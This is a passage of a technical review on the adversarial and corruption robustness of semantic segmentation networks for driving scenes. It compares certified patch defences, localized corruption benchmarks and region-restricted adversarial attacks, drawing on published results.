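Proving which labels a patch can change by analysing the trained network itself takes too much computation at realistic network sizes. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the most prestigious verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

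Some guarantees don't require analysing the network. A defender who knew where the patch was could paint over it and run the network on the result, and the output would not depend on the patch. Because the patch could be anywhere, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, run the network on many versions of the image, each with different parts hidden. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, was to their knowledge the first to certify segmentation against patches. It has two modes with different guarantees.

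Certified detection lets a patch change a label, provided that the system then raises an alert for that pixel. It works as follows.

1. Choose a set of masks such that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. Yatsura and colleagues use vertical strips as tall as the image.
2. Fill in each hidden strip with an inpainting model, a network that guesses missing image content from its surroundings.
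3. Segment every filled-in version, and also the original image.
4. At each pixel, compare the labels. If they all agree, accept the label, and otherwise raise an alert.

The strips must overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is at most W′ pixels wide and the strips are W″ pixels wide, each strip can start up to W″ − W′ + 1 pixels after the last. For a patch 100 pixels wide and strips 200 pixels wide, the first strip covers columns 1 to 200 and the second covers 102 to 301. A patch that starts at column 101 ends at column 200, so the first strip covers it, and a patch that starts at column 102 falls within the second. An image 2,048 pixels wide needs 20 of these strips, but would need 1,949 if the strips were only as wide as the patch.

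Suppose the network labels a pixel road in the clean image and in every masked version of it. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the strips hides it. The version with that strip is identical to the corresponding version of the clean image, so the network still labels the pixel road there. If the patch changes the pixel's label in the unmasked image to sidewalk, the two labels disagree and the system raises an alert, so the attacker can cause alerts but cannot change the label without causing one.

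This guarantee covers only pixels where all versions of the clean image agreed. Where they did not, a patch could produce agreement on a wrong label. In operation, the system may receive only the attacked image, in which case it cannot check whether the clean versions would have agreed. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this problem of certifying samples that already contain a patch after deployment.

Certified recovery is a stronger guarantee, because the output label itself must stay the same. Yatsura and colleagues divide the image into columns as wide as the largest allowed patch. With five versions of the image, the first shows only columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second shows only columns 2, 7, 12 and so on. After each version is inpainted and segmented, a vote across the results decides each pixel's label.

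A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, and each column is visible in only one version, so the patch can change at most two of the five votes. If all five agreed on the clean image, at least three still agree under attack, and the label does not change. In general, if a patch can affect T versions, the method needs at least 2T + 1 versions.

Recovery reduces accuracy more than detection does because each version shows only about a fifth of the image, and the inpainting model has to fill in the rest. In detection, each version hides only one strip.

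### How many pixels the certificates cover

Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K and on COCO-Stuff-10K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 171 classes. They certified detection against patches covering 1% of the image and recovery against patches covering 0.5%. On a Cityscapes frame, these would be squares about 145 and 102 pixels wide. The table gives the share of pixels whose labels are both correct and certified with column masks.

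| Dataset and network | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch | Ordinary mIoU | mIoU in recovery mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | 63.6% | 46.2% | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| ADE20K, Swin-B | 61.4% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 22.4% |
| ADE20K, PSPNet | 60.6% | 44.9% | 44.4% | 19.2% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | 47.1% | 29.5% | 37.8% | 21.9% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, DeepLab v3 | 46.6% | 28.7% | 37.8% | 23.1% |

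BEiT-B and Swin-B are transformers and the other networks are convolutional, but the share of pixels certified on ADE20K hardly differs between the two types. This is as expected, because the proof depends on hiding the patch before the network runs, not on how the network spreads context. PSPNet's pooling means the receptive-field bound guarantees nothing for that network, but Demasked Smoothing can still certify 60.6% of its pixels.

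The certified share is also a stricter measure than accuracy outside M, because a certified pixel withstands every placement of the patch, including those that cover the pixel.

Larger patches mainly affect recovery. On 200 ADE20K images, detection figures stayed high even for patches covering 5% of the image, while recovery figures slowly worsened as the patch grew to 2%.

The choice of masks also affects the certified share, which fell from 46.2% to 31.7% when Yatsura and colleagues used horizontal rows instead of columns for recovery with BEiT-B. They attribute the drop to the clear horizon in most images, which means that a vertical slice contains some sky, some ground and most of what lies between, while a horizontal slice may contain only sky.

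Recovery mode reduces BEiT-B's mIoU by more than half, even on images that haven't been attacked. Detection leaves the network's output unchanged, but it raised false alerts on about 20% of correctly labelled pixels in clean images, which is too many for a car to brake at every alert.

Averages over pixels again hide weaker results on small objects. For BEiT-B in detection mode, the certified share of a class's true pixels averaged 57.3% over large classes such as road, building and sky, but 32.6% over all classes. In recovery mode, the figures were 41.3% and 13.0%. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a patch can cover a small object entirely.

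The certificates also do little to rule out false objects. Yatsura and colleagues could not derive a useful lower bound on mIoU, because an uncertified pixel might take any label under attack. A patch might therefore create a false pedestrian on uncertified road while every certified pixel keeps its label.

A certified share can also look reasonable when the segmentation is useless, so it is informative only alongside ordinary accuracy. For comparison, Yatsura and colleagues adapted an older certificate for classifiers, which keeps one narrow column of the image visible and hides the rest. Without inpainting, it certified 28.0% of pixels as correct, but its mIoU was 0.42%.

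The method is also slow. On five data-centre GPUs, it took about 1.2 hours to certify recovery for the 2,000 ADE20K validation images and 2 hours to certify detection. That is roughly 11 and 18 GPU-seconds per image, while a car's camera records many images per second.

Later work on image classifiers addresses some of these problems. *CertMask* (2025) constructs masks that provably cover every patch position, and the computation needed for certification grows only linearly. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that the classifier gets wrong or whose masked versions receive different predictions, which earlier methods could not certify. Such differences also leave pixels uncertified in Demasked Smoothing, so extending the 2025 detection work to segmentation could be valuable.

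### One attack on many pixels

Demasked Smoothing certifies each pixel separately, as if the attacker could choose a different patch for each one, although the attacker has only one patch and must place it in a single location.

In the network with the 15-pixel receptive field, every pixel is within reach of some patch placement, so the receptive-field argument cannot certify any individual pixel. But one 100 × 100 patch can change at most 12,996 of the 2,097,152 labels, so at least 99.38% of them survive any single attack, though we can't know in advance which ones. A guarantee on the number of predictions that survive together is called a collective certificate.

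Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, a paper that first appeared in 2021, worked out a general method. Their attacker has a budget, a limit on the total amount of change to the input. Let b_m be the change at input location m, and let ψ_m(n) be 1 if m lies in the receptive field of output n and 0 otherwise. Let p_n be the smallest amount of change that an individual certificate for output n cannot rule out. Output n can fall only if

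Σ_m b_m · ψ_m(n) ≥ p_n.

The method searches for the division of the attacker's budget that changes the most predictions, and certifies the number that remain unchanged. Suppose two pixels have receptive fields that do not overlap, changing the prediction at either pixel takes three units of the budget, and the attacker has five. The attacker can change either prediction but not both.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on graphs, where a network labels each node from its neighbours. On Citeseer, a network of linked scientific papers, the average number of feature changes they could certify rose from 7 to 352. But the gain depends on small receptive fields. If every output depends on the whole input, every change can affect every output, and the method gives the same result as certifying each output separately. Global context limits the receptive-field bound in the same way.

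In their later *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) allow every output to depend on the whole image, as long as it depends mostly on nearby parts. Their method builds on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the image many times and takes a majority vote over the predictions. If the vote is clear enough, a small change to the image cannot overturn it. The method adds little noise near the pixels being labelled and more noise far away. The labels then stay fairly accurate, and a distant change has to be large to alter them.

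They measured the size of a change by its ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all colour values. For one segmentation network, combining the individual certificates into a collective one raised the largest change they could certify from 0.45 to 1.15. But the method needs separate noise samples for each part of the image. With the same total number of samples, the standard method did better over most of the accuracy range. Massena and colleagues cite a running time of 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image for the localized method.

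Massena and colleagues found a much faster alternative. They train the network to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its outputs never change by more than L times the change in the input. Each correctly labelled pixel has a margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. To flip that pixel's label, an attacker must change the input by at least R = margin / (√2 · L). To bound the damage from one attack of size ε, they add up R² over the pixels, starting with the smallest R, and stop before the sum exceeds ε². The number of pixels in the sum is the most that any attack of that size can flip.

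This certificate is also collective, but it doesn't need small receptive fields, because it limits the total change across all outputs. It took about 0.1 seconds for a 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes image and guaranteed a pixel accuracy of 81.8% at ε = 0.1. Randomized smoothing reached 83.1% on an ordinary network but took about 62 seconds. Massena and colleagues left out transformers, because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz-continuous.

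These budgets are much smaller than the change a patch can make. If colour values run from 0 to 1, repainting a 100 × 100 patch in three colour channels can produce a change of √30,000, or about 173. Limiting the change in each value to 16/255, the smaller limit in the benchmark of Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, still allows a change of about 11. The certificate at ε = 0.1 therefore covers neither a poster nor the localized attacks that researchers use for diagnosis. It shows that segmentation can be certified quickly, but not yet against patches.

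*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies multi-label image classifiers, which can assign several labels to one image, against patches by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. It also includes a procedure that gives tighter bounds when the attacker has only one patch, plausibly because a single patch cannot be at the worst position for every label at once. The same reasoning should apply to the labels of a segmentation map.

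### Certificates for object detectors

Masking also works for detectors, with some changes because they output a list of boxes. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies detectors against hiding attacks, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, hiding a different side of the line each time. If the line does not cross the patch, one of the two masked images does not contain the patch, and the detector can still find the object in that image if enough of the object is visible.

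This produces many boxes for the same object, so ObjectSeeker removes those that match a box from the unmasked image and merges the rest. An attacker could target the removal step, so the certificate has to prove that at least one remaining box has the right class and covers a set share of the object, though it may be too large. The certificate applies only to missed objects, so a patch could still make the detector report an object that isn't there.

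ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues, certifies objects separately against patches far from the object, close to it and on top of it. Distant patches are the most relevant to spatial robustness, and certifying objects even against these is hard. DetectorGuard, the only earlier method of this kind, could certify about 30% of objects on the VOC dataset and about 10% on COCO against one distant patch covering 1% of the image. In their experiments, ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard and reduced ordinary performance by about 1%.

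### Assumptions about size, shape and number

All the patch certificates above assume a limit on the patch. Demasked Smoothing needs a maximum patch size to set its masks. ObjectSeeker can run without knowing the patch's size, shape or position, but Xiang and colleagues point out that certification still requires this information, because nobody can certify against an attacker with unknown abilities. *CertMask* leaves unknown patch sizes to future work.

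A limit on patch size as a share of the image is hard to apply to a moving car. When the car halves its distance to a poster, the poster covers four times as much of the image, so a patch that covered 0.5% now covers 2%. A certificate for patches up to 0.5% then no longer applies, even though the car is closer to whatever it might fail to see.

The guarantee covers a patch of any shape that fits inside the assumed rectangle. With the column masks of Demasked Smoothing, only the patch's width matters, because the strips run the full height of the image. A tall banner is therefore no harder to certify against than a small square of the same width, but a wide banner is harder.

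The number of patches matters more. Two patches could change four votes instead of two, so recovery with column masks would need nine versions of the image, each showing only a ninth of it. Detection would need masks that hide two strips at a time, increasing the number of masks from 20 to 190. In ObjectSeeker, if one patch were above and to the left of an object and another were below and to the right, no masked version of the image would show the object and hide both patches. Xiang and colleagues focus on a single patch but also discuss multiple patches.

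The masking proofs also require every pixel outside the patch to stay exactly the same. Digital attacks meet this condition because they change only the pixels in the patch. But in a physical scene, a bright poster or low sun can change the camera's exposure, and so the colours of the whole image. The guarantee then no longer strictly holds, even if the patch is small enough.

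## Benchmark tests with natural corruption in part of the image

Certificates bound the worst damage an attacker could do within a limit. Snow, sensor noise and low sun aren't chosen by an attacker, so the average loss in performance over typical examples is usually more useful, and a benchmark can measure it.

The older benchmarks corrupt the whole image. In Kamann and Rother's benchmark, PSPNet scored 78.8% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, 60.4% after changes in brightness, 11.0% under Gaussian noise (random changes to the colour values) and 8.4% in synthetic snow. Corruptions that destroy texture, such as noise and snow, generally reduced accuracy more than those that preserve some of it, such as blur and changes in brightness.

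Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues apply the same types of corruption to parts of the image. They divide each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images into blocks of 256 × 256 pixels and corrupt each block with a probability of 0.5, so that the corruption covers half the image on average. They choose the corrupted blocks anew for each image, use the same random seeds for every network, and average the results over five runs. They shrink the images to save computation but do not give the new size, which determines how large the blocks are relative to the scene. A full-size image has 32 blocks, but at 512 × 1024 pixels, the size Nakka and Salzmann used, it would have eight, each half as tall as the image.

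Twelve of the 14 networks are mainly convolutional and come from six families. The other two, SegFormer-B0 and SegFormer-B1, are small transformers from a single family.

### Noise, snow and brightness

The table shows pixel accuracy for seven of the networks at the highest of five severity levels.

| Network | Clean | Noise, inside | Noise, outside | Snow, inside | Snow, outside | Brightness, inside | Brightness, outside |
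|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 42.2% | 77.7% | 21.1% | 74.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3% | 34.8% | 73.0% | 19.6% | 69.9% | 62.0% | 75.7% |
| BiSeNet, ResNet-101 | 82.3% | 22.4% | 70.7% | 19.8% | 68.2% | 53.7% | 74.1% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 80.6% | 16.3% | 58.1% | 22.3% | 66.1% | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| DeepLabV3, MobileNet | 76.7% | 20.2% | 57.6% | 25.2% | 59.9% | 59.2% | 69.4% |
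| PSPNet | 81.6% | 15.6% | 59.8% | 11.6% | 60.4% | 49.1% | 71.6% |
| PIDNet-M | 80.6% | 10.1% | 64.4% | 22.6% | 67.1% | 48.9% | 71.2% |

PSPNet is slightly more accurate than SegFormer-B1 on clean images, but 18 points less accurate outside the noisy blocks. Since the blocks are random, clean accuracy inside and outside them should be close to clean accuracy over the whole image, which allows a rough estimate of the relative corruption error. Outside the blocks, SegFormer-B1 loses about 4% of its correct labels and PSPNet about 27%. Inside them, SegFormer-B1 loses about 48% and PSPNet about 81%.

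PSPNet's loss outside the blocks shows that damage can spread through context even when nobody has optimised it to do so.

Under the strongest corruption, the two SegFormers have the highest accuracy outside the blocks for all three corruption types. Under milder corruption, some convolutional networks match or beat them. With the mildest brightness corruption, DDRNet-23 scores 81.7% outside the blocks and SegFormer-B1 scores 80.2%. In the lightest snow, PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L score higher than SegFormer-B0, though they are also more accurate on clean images.

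Inside the blocks, SegFormer has a clear lead only under noise. In the heaviest snow, all 14 networks score between 11.6% and 25.2%, and the best is DeepLabV3 with a MobileNet backbone, which has the third-lowest clean accuracy. Labelling every pixel as road would probably beat most of these scores, because road is such a large class. The snow therefore seems to push predictions towards wrong classes, rather than just hiding the scene and leaving the network to guess from position.

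For brightness, DDRNet-23 scores highest inside the blocks at severity level 1 (78.7%), DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone at level 3 (71.7%), and SegFormer-B1 at level 5 (66.0%). Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues conclude that no network is consistently better inside the blocks for snow or brightness, and that convolutional networks remain valid alternatives in these cases.

Another test varied the corrupted share of the image at severity level 3. When snow covers only a small share, both convolutional DeepLabV3 networks do about as well as SegFormer, inside and outside the blocks. As the share grows, their error rises faster than SegFormer's. Under Gaussian noise, SegFormer does much better even when the share is small.

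Corrupting a larger share of the blocks also brings the corruption closer to the remaining clean pixels. If 10% of the blocks are corrupted, there is a 66% chance that all four blocks beside a clean block are clean too, provided it is away from the image border. At 50%, that chance is about 6%. No pixel in a clean block is more than 128 pixels from the block's edge, and 83% are within about 75 pixels. The trained network that Luo and colleagues measured had an effective receptive field about 150 pixels across, which extends about 75 pixels in each direction. Short-range convolution could therefore cause much of the loss in accuracy outside the corrupted blocks. Reporting accuracy by distance from the nearest corrupted block would separate this from long-range effects.

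### Whether attention explains SegFormer's lead

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues believe that SegFormer's advantage comes largely from global attention. They think it lets the network use features from clean regions when labeling a damaged one, and distribute robust features across the image more efficiently. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because no experiment changes only the attention.

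The snow results fit less well with the explanation that attention supplies missing content from clean regions. Attention should then help inside the snowy blocks too, but at severity levels 3 and 5 SegFormer-B1 does slightly worse there than both DeepLabV3 networks. Perhaps the network attends to the snow itself. Or perhaps SegFormer's features are less sensitive to noise, and clean regions have little to do with its lead under noise. In that case, the lead should be just as large when noise covers the whole image.

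Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also use attention to explain why the ranking reverses under a deliberate attack. Both explanations could be true, but because attention is used to explain both good and bad results, they need a more direct test than a ranking.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues used ready-made pretrained networks, which differ in training, pretraining, size and overall design as well as in attention. The backbone can also matter a lot. Outside the blocks with the strongest noise, BiSeNet loses about 39% of its correct labels with the weakest of its three backbones, 20% with ResNet-18 and 14% with ResNet-101. The gap between the best and worst BiSeNet is larger than the gap between the best BiSeNet and SegFormer-B1.

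Pretraining can have a large effect too. The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested networks on driving scenes with bad weather, lens effects and unfamiliar objects. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two small vision transformers with the same type of decoder, both fine-tuned on Cityscapes. The one that started from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a vast image collection, averaged 66.5% mIoU over five test sets, while the one pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1K averaged 44.9%. Both use self-attention throughout, so attention cannot account for the gap, though some of the gap may already exist on clean images. The much larger SegFormer-B5 averaged 67.4%, and a convolutional DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone averaged 65.3%.

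Kamann and Rother warn that comparing different networks allows "no conclusions" about which parts of their architecture affect robustness. So they changed individual components of DeepLabv3+ and retrained it after each change, more than 100 times in total. With their strongest backbone on Cityscapes, adding global average pooling left clean mIoU at 78.6% but lowered mIoU under Gaussian noise from 14.9% to 9.7%. Replacing dilated convolutions with ordinary ones, which narrows the context, lowered mIoU under the same noise to 7.7%.

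One way of widening context therefore made the network more vulnerable to noise, while another made it less vulnerable. This pattern also depends on the data, because global pooling improved overall robustness for every backbone tested on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The corruptions covered the whole image, but the same method would work for corrupted blocks. One could retrain SegFormer with its attention restricted to nearby positions, keeping the pretraining data and model size fixed, and see whether its lead disappears.

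### Random blocks and real faults

Square blocks of snow with clean road between them do not occur on a real street. Falling snow affects the whole scene, and low sun washes out one connected area. The closest real counterpart may be a video transmission fault, which can damage a picture in rectangular blocks.

Scattering the corrupted blocks probably raises accuracy inside them, because most have a clean neighbour that should help the network recover their content. It probably also lowers accuracy in the clean blocks, because most of them border a corrupted one. A single connected area of corruption of the same total size might well give lower accuracy inside and higher accuracy outside. The blocks also add straight edges that are not in the scene, and these may cause some of the errors. Repeating the test with corruption that fades in gradually at the block borders would show how many.

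The noise is also artificial. Kamann and Rother found the standard synthetic corruptions not realistic enough, so they built a noise model in which dark pixels are noisier than bright ones, as in real cameras. PSPNet scored 32.4% mIoU with this noise and 11.0% with Gaussian noise, though the two may differ in overall strength. SegFormer's lead inside the blocks is clearest with Gaussian noise, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with the more realistic noise.

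Glare raises a different problem because it has no edge. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates it by adding a bright spot to the image. At distance d from the centre, each colour value rises by

α · 255 · exp(−d² / 2r²),

up to the maximum of 255, where α is between 1 and 1.5 and r is between 150 and 300 pixels. With α = 1 and r = 300, a pixel 600 pixels from the centre still rises by about 35 steps. That is more than the 32 steps that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues allow in their strongest localized attack. If an evaluator draws M around only the brightest part, errors outside it may come from changed pixels there and tell us nothing certain about context.

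Dirt on a lens is out of focus and often partly transparent. *Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible* (2026) simulates it on Cityscapes as dimming and a colour shift that vary across the image. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) divides the frame into a 10 × 10 grid and places random spots in every cell. The spots are stronger where the picture is bright. Unlike the benchmark's blocks, damage like this can cover the whole frame thinly and leave few large clean areas.

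*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) masks one randomly placed rectangle in each Cityscapes image to represent a vehicle or pedestrian blocking the view. A single connected region is more realistic than scattered blocks. But a real vehicle has a correct label of its own, unlike a blank rectangle, and a network might handle the familiar object much better.

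The BRAVO challenge comes closer to measuring how local lens faults affect segmentation. Its test sets include 500 Cityscapes images with synthetic raindrops on the lens and 308 with synthetic light flares. Vu and colleagues exclude pixels hidden by the brightest part of a flare, so the flare score resembles accuracy outside M. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) reports scores of 50.6 on flares and 51.5 on raindrops for SegFormer-B5, and 50.9 and 52.0 for the ResNet-101 DeepLabv3+.

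SegFormer has no lead on flares and raindrops, but these scores combine mIoU with measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, so a much less accurate network can score higher. Over all the relevant test sets, one ResNet-101 entry with 43.2% mIoU got a combined score of 58.7, while SegFormer-B5, with 67.4% mIoU, got 45.3. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence against SegFormer's lead in the block tests.

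Few real photographs of such faults exist. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018) reports that the first version of WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes from around the world, had 70 validation and 156 test images. They cover ten types of hazard, including interference from the windscreen. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, use WoodScape, a dataset of images from soiled car cameras, but they train networks to find the dirt (in effect, to estimate M) rather than to label the scene behind it. They also found imprecise annotations in the dataset and data leakage between its parts, which can inflate published scores.

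Ordinary photographs taken through a dirty lens lack a clean version of the same scene, which is needed to calculate the relative corruption error. Photographing a static scene twice, once through a dirty lens and once through a clean one, would solve this, and both pictures could use the same labels.

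## Attacks on a fixed region of the image

Noise causes errors outside the corrupted region only by accident, but an attacker who knows the network can aim for them. Nakka and Salzmann introduced such attacks in 2019 and published the final version in 2020, a year before SegFormer appeared.

### The indirect attacks of 2019 and 2020

For a corrupted region M and a fooling region F, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

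Σ_{j: F_j = 1} J(t_j, f(x + M·δ)_j) + Σ_{j: F_j = 0} J(y_j, f(x + M·δ)_j).

Here t_j is the label the attacker wants at pixel j, and y_j is the label the network gives that pixel in the clean image. J is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to a label. It is about 0.1 for a label with a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. The first sum falls as the pixels in F take on the attacker's labels. The second rises if the labels elsewhere change, so including it helps keep the output plausible. If a car turns into road and nothing else changes, the result looks like an ordinary empty street, which a monitoring system would find harder to recognise as an attack.

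Nakka and Salzmann used 150 Cityscapes images, reduced to 512 × 1024 pixels, in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the frame. F contained everything that can move, including pedestrians, and M contained some or all of the static background. They assumed that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients.

Nakka and Salzmann tested five networks. FCN, an early fully convolutional network, has no special module for context. DRN widens its context with dilated convolutions, and PSPNet does so with pooling. PSANet connects each position to all the others with learned weights, and DANet uses attention over positions and channels. They also tested a sixth network, U-Net, which appears only in the supplement to the 2019 version. They had to train it themselves and reached a clean mIoU of just 0.34.

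The table gives the share of pixels in F that took the attacker's chosen label. In the first attack column, the attacker could change the whole static background, but could shift each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.6 steps out of 255). In the other columns, the attacker could shift each value by up to 0.5, but only at least 50, 100 or 150 pixels away from any moving object.

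| Network | Clean mIoU | Whole background, ε = 0.01 | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 0.64 | 56% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 79% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 85% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 85% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | 0.34 | 76% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

Indirect attacks on FCN succeeded 61% of the time when the attacker could change the whole background by up to 0.5. But they had almost no effect when the perturbation was 50 pixels away from the target.

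The table counts only the vehicle pixels that were given the chosen label, so it understates how many changed label. When the altered pixels were at least 100 pixels away, PSANet mislabeled 97% of the targeted pixels, compared with the 65% in the table.

The 2020 paper calls its perturbations imperceptible. This is believable for the first attack column, where no value changes by more than three steps out of 255, but less so for the distance tests. At 100 pixels, the largest change in the attack on PSANet averaged 0.25, or 64 steps, although most values changed far less. A second version of the attack, which limited the ℓ₂ norm of the perturbation instead, succeeded on 66% of PSANet's targeted pixels at the same distance. Its total change was less than a third as large, so the high success rate did not depend on the first version's generous limit. The ℓ₂ results for PSPNet are less reliable,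 because the main text gives 23% at 100 pixels and the supplement gives 56%.

### Accuracy or context

Nakka and Salzmann concluded that more accurate segmentation networks are more vulnerable to indirect attacks. They argued that the context these networks use to improve accuracy on clean images also carries a perturbation to distant parts of the image. Their data support the claim about context much better than the claim about accuracy.

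When the changes are at least 150 pixels away, the five main networks rank in nearly the same order by attack success rate as by clean mIoU. The rank correlation is 0.8, where 1 means the orders match and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. But a random order of five networks would match at least that well about one time in 15. Adding U-Net lowers the correlation to about 0.15, because U-Net is by far the least accurate of the six but as vulnerable as PSANet at that distance. U-Net may be a special case, since a badly trained network could be fragile for other reasons. Still, the pattern is weak evidence for a general rule if adding one network can erase it. The clean scores also come from full-size images, whereas the attacks used images of half the width and height.

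The best evidence on context comes from comparing FCN, PSPNet and PSANet, which all use a ResNet-50 backbone. FCN was also trained together with PSANet. At 100 pixels, the attack succeeded on 0% of the targeted pixels for FCN, 60% for PSPNet and 65% for PSANet. These networks differ mainly in their context module, which probably causes the gap. DANet and DRN have different backbones, so their results are harder to interpret.

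In another experiment, Nakka and Salzmann fitted a single perturbation on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on 400 others, placing it in the centre of each image and allowing changes of up to 0.3. When it covered 1% of the image, it changed 37% of PSANet's labels but only 3% of PSPNet's and 2% of FCN's. PSANet and PSPNet are almost equally accurate, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. At 9% of the image, it changed 90% of PSANet's labels, 83% of PSPNet's and 18% of FCN's. These percentages cover the whole image, including the perturbed region, which could itself account for half of FCN's 18%.

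The PASCAL VOC tests covered only FCN and PSANet, and which of the two was more affected depended on the size of the perturbed region. When the region covered 1% of the image, the perturbation changed 6% of FCN's labels and 4% of PSANet's. At 9%, it changed 20% of FCN's and 56% of PSANet's. Even the claim about context therefore needs to be qualified by region size.

Later results count against the claim about accuracy. DDRNet-23 and BiSeNet with a ResNet-101 backbone have the highest clean accuracy of the 14 networks that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested, at 83.2% and 82.3%. The benchmark classes both among the networks that are more robust to local attacks. The two SegFormers are slightly less accurate but much more vulnerable to them.

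Context can also reduce the effect of an attack. *SegTrans* (2025) studies transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it against another. It notes that associations between objects, such as a motorcycle and its rider, weaken the perturbation and help a network label both objects correctly. It therefore optimises the perturbation on versions of the image that keep only a few random rectangles, which breaks up the associations. Context might thus protect a network from attackers who lack its weights but expose it to those who have them. Nakka and Salzmann mainly tested attackers who have the weights, partly because earlier work had found that attacks transfer poorly between segmentation networks.

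### Why one attack finds only part of the damage

A perturbation in one region has to change many labels at once, but what causes errors in one group of pixels may not cause them in another. Suppose raising some internal feature makes the network mislabel the road, while lowering it makes the network mislabel the cars. A single perturbation could then cause either error, but not both.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues perturbed a 100 × 100 region in the centre of a street scene, with a limit of 32/255. They attacked the road, the sky and the cars in separate runs, and each run produced a different pattern of errors. When they attacked all classes together, the errors looked much like those from the road attack, possibly because road covers most of the image and so contributes most of the terms in the objective. Someone who saw only the combined result might conclude that the cars were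 safe from attack.

The same thing happened within a single class. An attack on every car pixel made the network misclassify only some of them. When the team removed those pixels from F and attacked again, the network misclassified car pixels that the first attack had not affected, and a third attack added more. Keeping the already misclassified pixels in F had apparently made the others harder to attack.

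There is a mathematical reason why they might. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, analyse the cross-entropy loss, which many attacks maximise. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct label at a pixel. The loss there is −log p, which keeps growing without limit as p approaches zero, long after the label has changed. The gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel's K class scores satisfies

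K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖g‖² ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − p)².

On Cityscapes, K is 19. If the attack has already fooled the network at one pixel, with p = 0.01, and the network still labels another correctly, with p = 0.99, then by these bounds the gradient at the fooled pixel is between 10 and 137 times as large as at the other. The optimiser therefore mostly increases the loss at pixels that are already misclassified.

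Nakka and Salzmann had encountered a version of this problem in 2019. The loss terms for labels they wanted to keep could dominate those for labels they wanted to change, so they left a pixel out of the loss once it had the desired label with a confidence of at least 0.3.

A single attack can therefore fail to fool all the pixels either because no perturbation can fool them all at once or because one exists and the optimiser doesn't find it. In the second case, the test makes the network look safer than it is.

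### Repeating the attack on the remaining pixels

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues generalized their car experiment into a procedure they call region-aware multi-attack adversarial analysis. For one image and one region M, it works as follows.

1. Run the network on the clean image, and let F be all the pixels it labels correctly. Start an output map that holds these clean predictions.
2. Attack the pixels in F, changing colours only inside M.
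3. Find the pixels in F that now have a wrong label, and copy those wrong labels into the output map.
4. Remove these pixels from F.
5. Compute a new perturbation in the same region M against the smaller F, and repeat for a set number of attacks.
6. Score the accumulated map against the true labels.

A pixel stays marked as wrong in the map even if it is classified correctly under a later attack. The procedure also has no equivalent of Nakka and Salzmann's second sum, so it does not penalize label changes elsewhere.

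As published, the first F includes the pixels inside M, where the network is easiest to fool. The benchmark scores only pixels outside M, so the first attack may be partly optimized for pixels that don't count. From the second attack on, F excludes most of the pixels inside M.

In the main tests, the region was in the centre of the image and the team ran three attacks of 50 optimisation steps each. With a 100 × 100 region, SegFormer's accuracy outside M fell from 0.73 to 0.25 at a limit of 16/255, and to 0.17 at 32/255. These are relative corruption errors of about 0.66 and 0.77. (The clean score of 0.73 is lower than either SegFormer's score in the benchmark's table for natural corruption, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

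With a 200 × 200 region at 16/255, SegFormer's RCE rose from about 0.6 with one attack to about 0.95 with five. If clean accuracy was again 0.73, only about 4% of the pixels outside M were labeled correctly and kept that label under all five attacks. PSPNet's error also rose sharply with repeated attacks, while the error of networks with less global context rose less.

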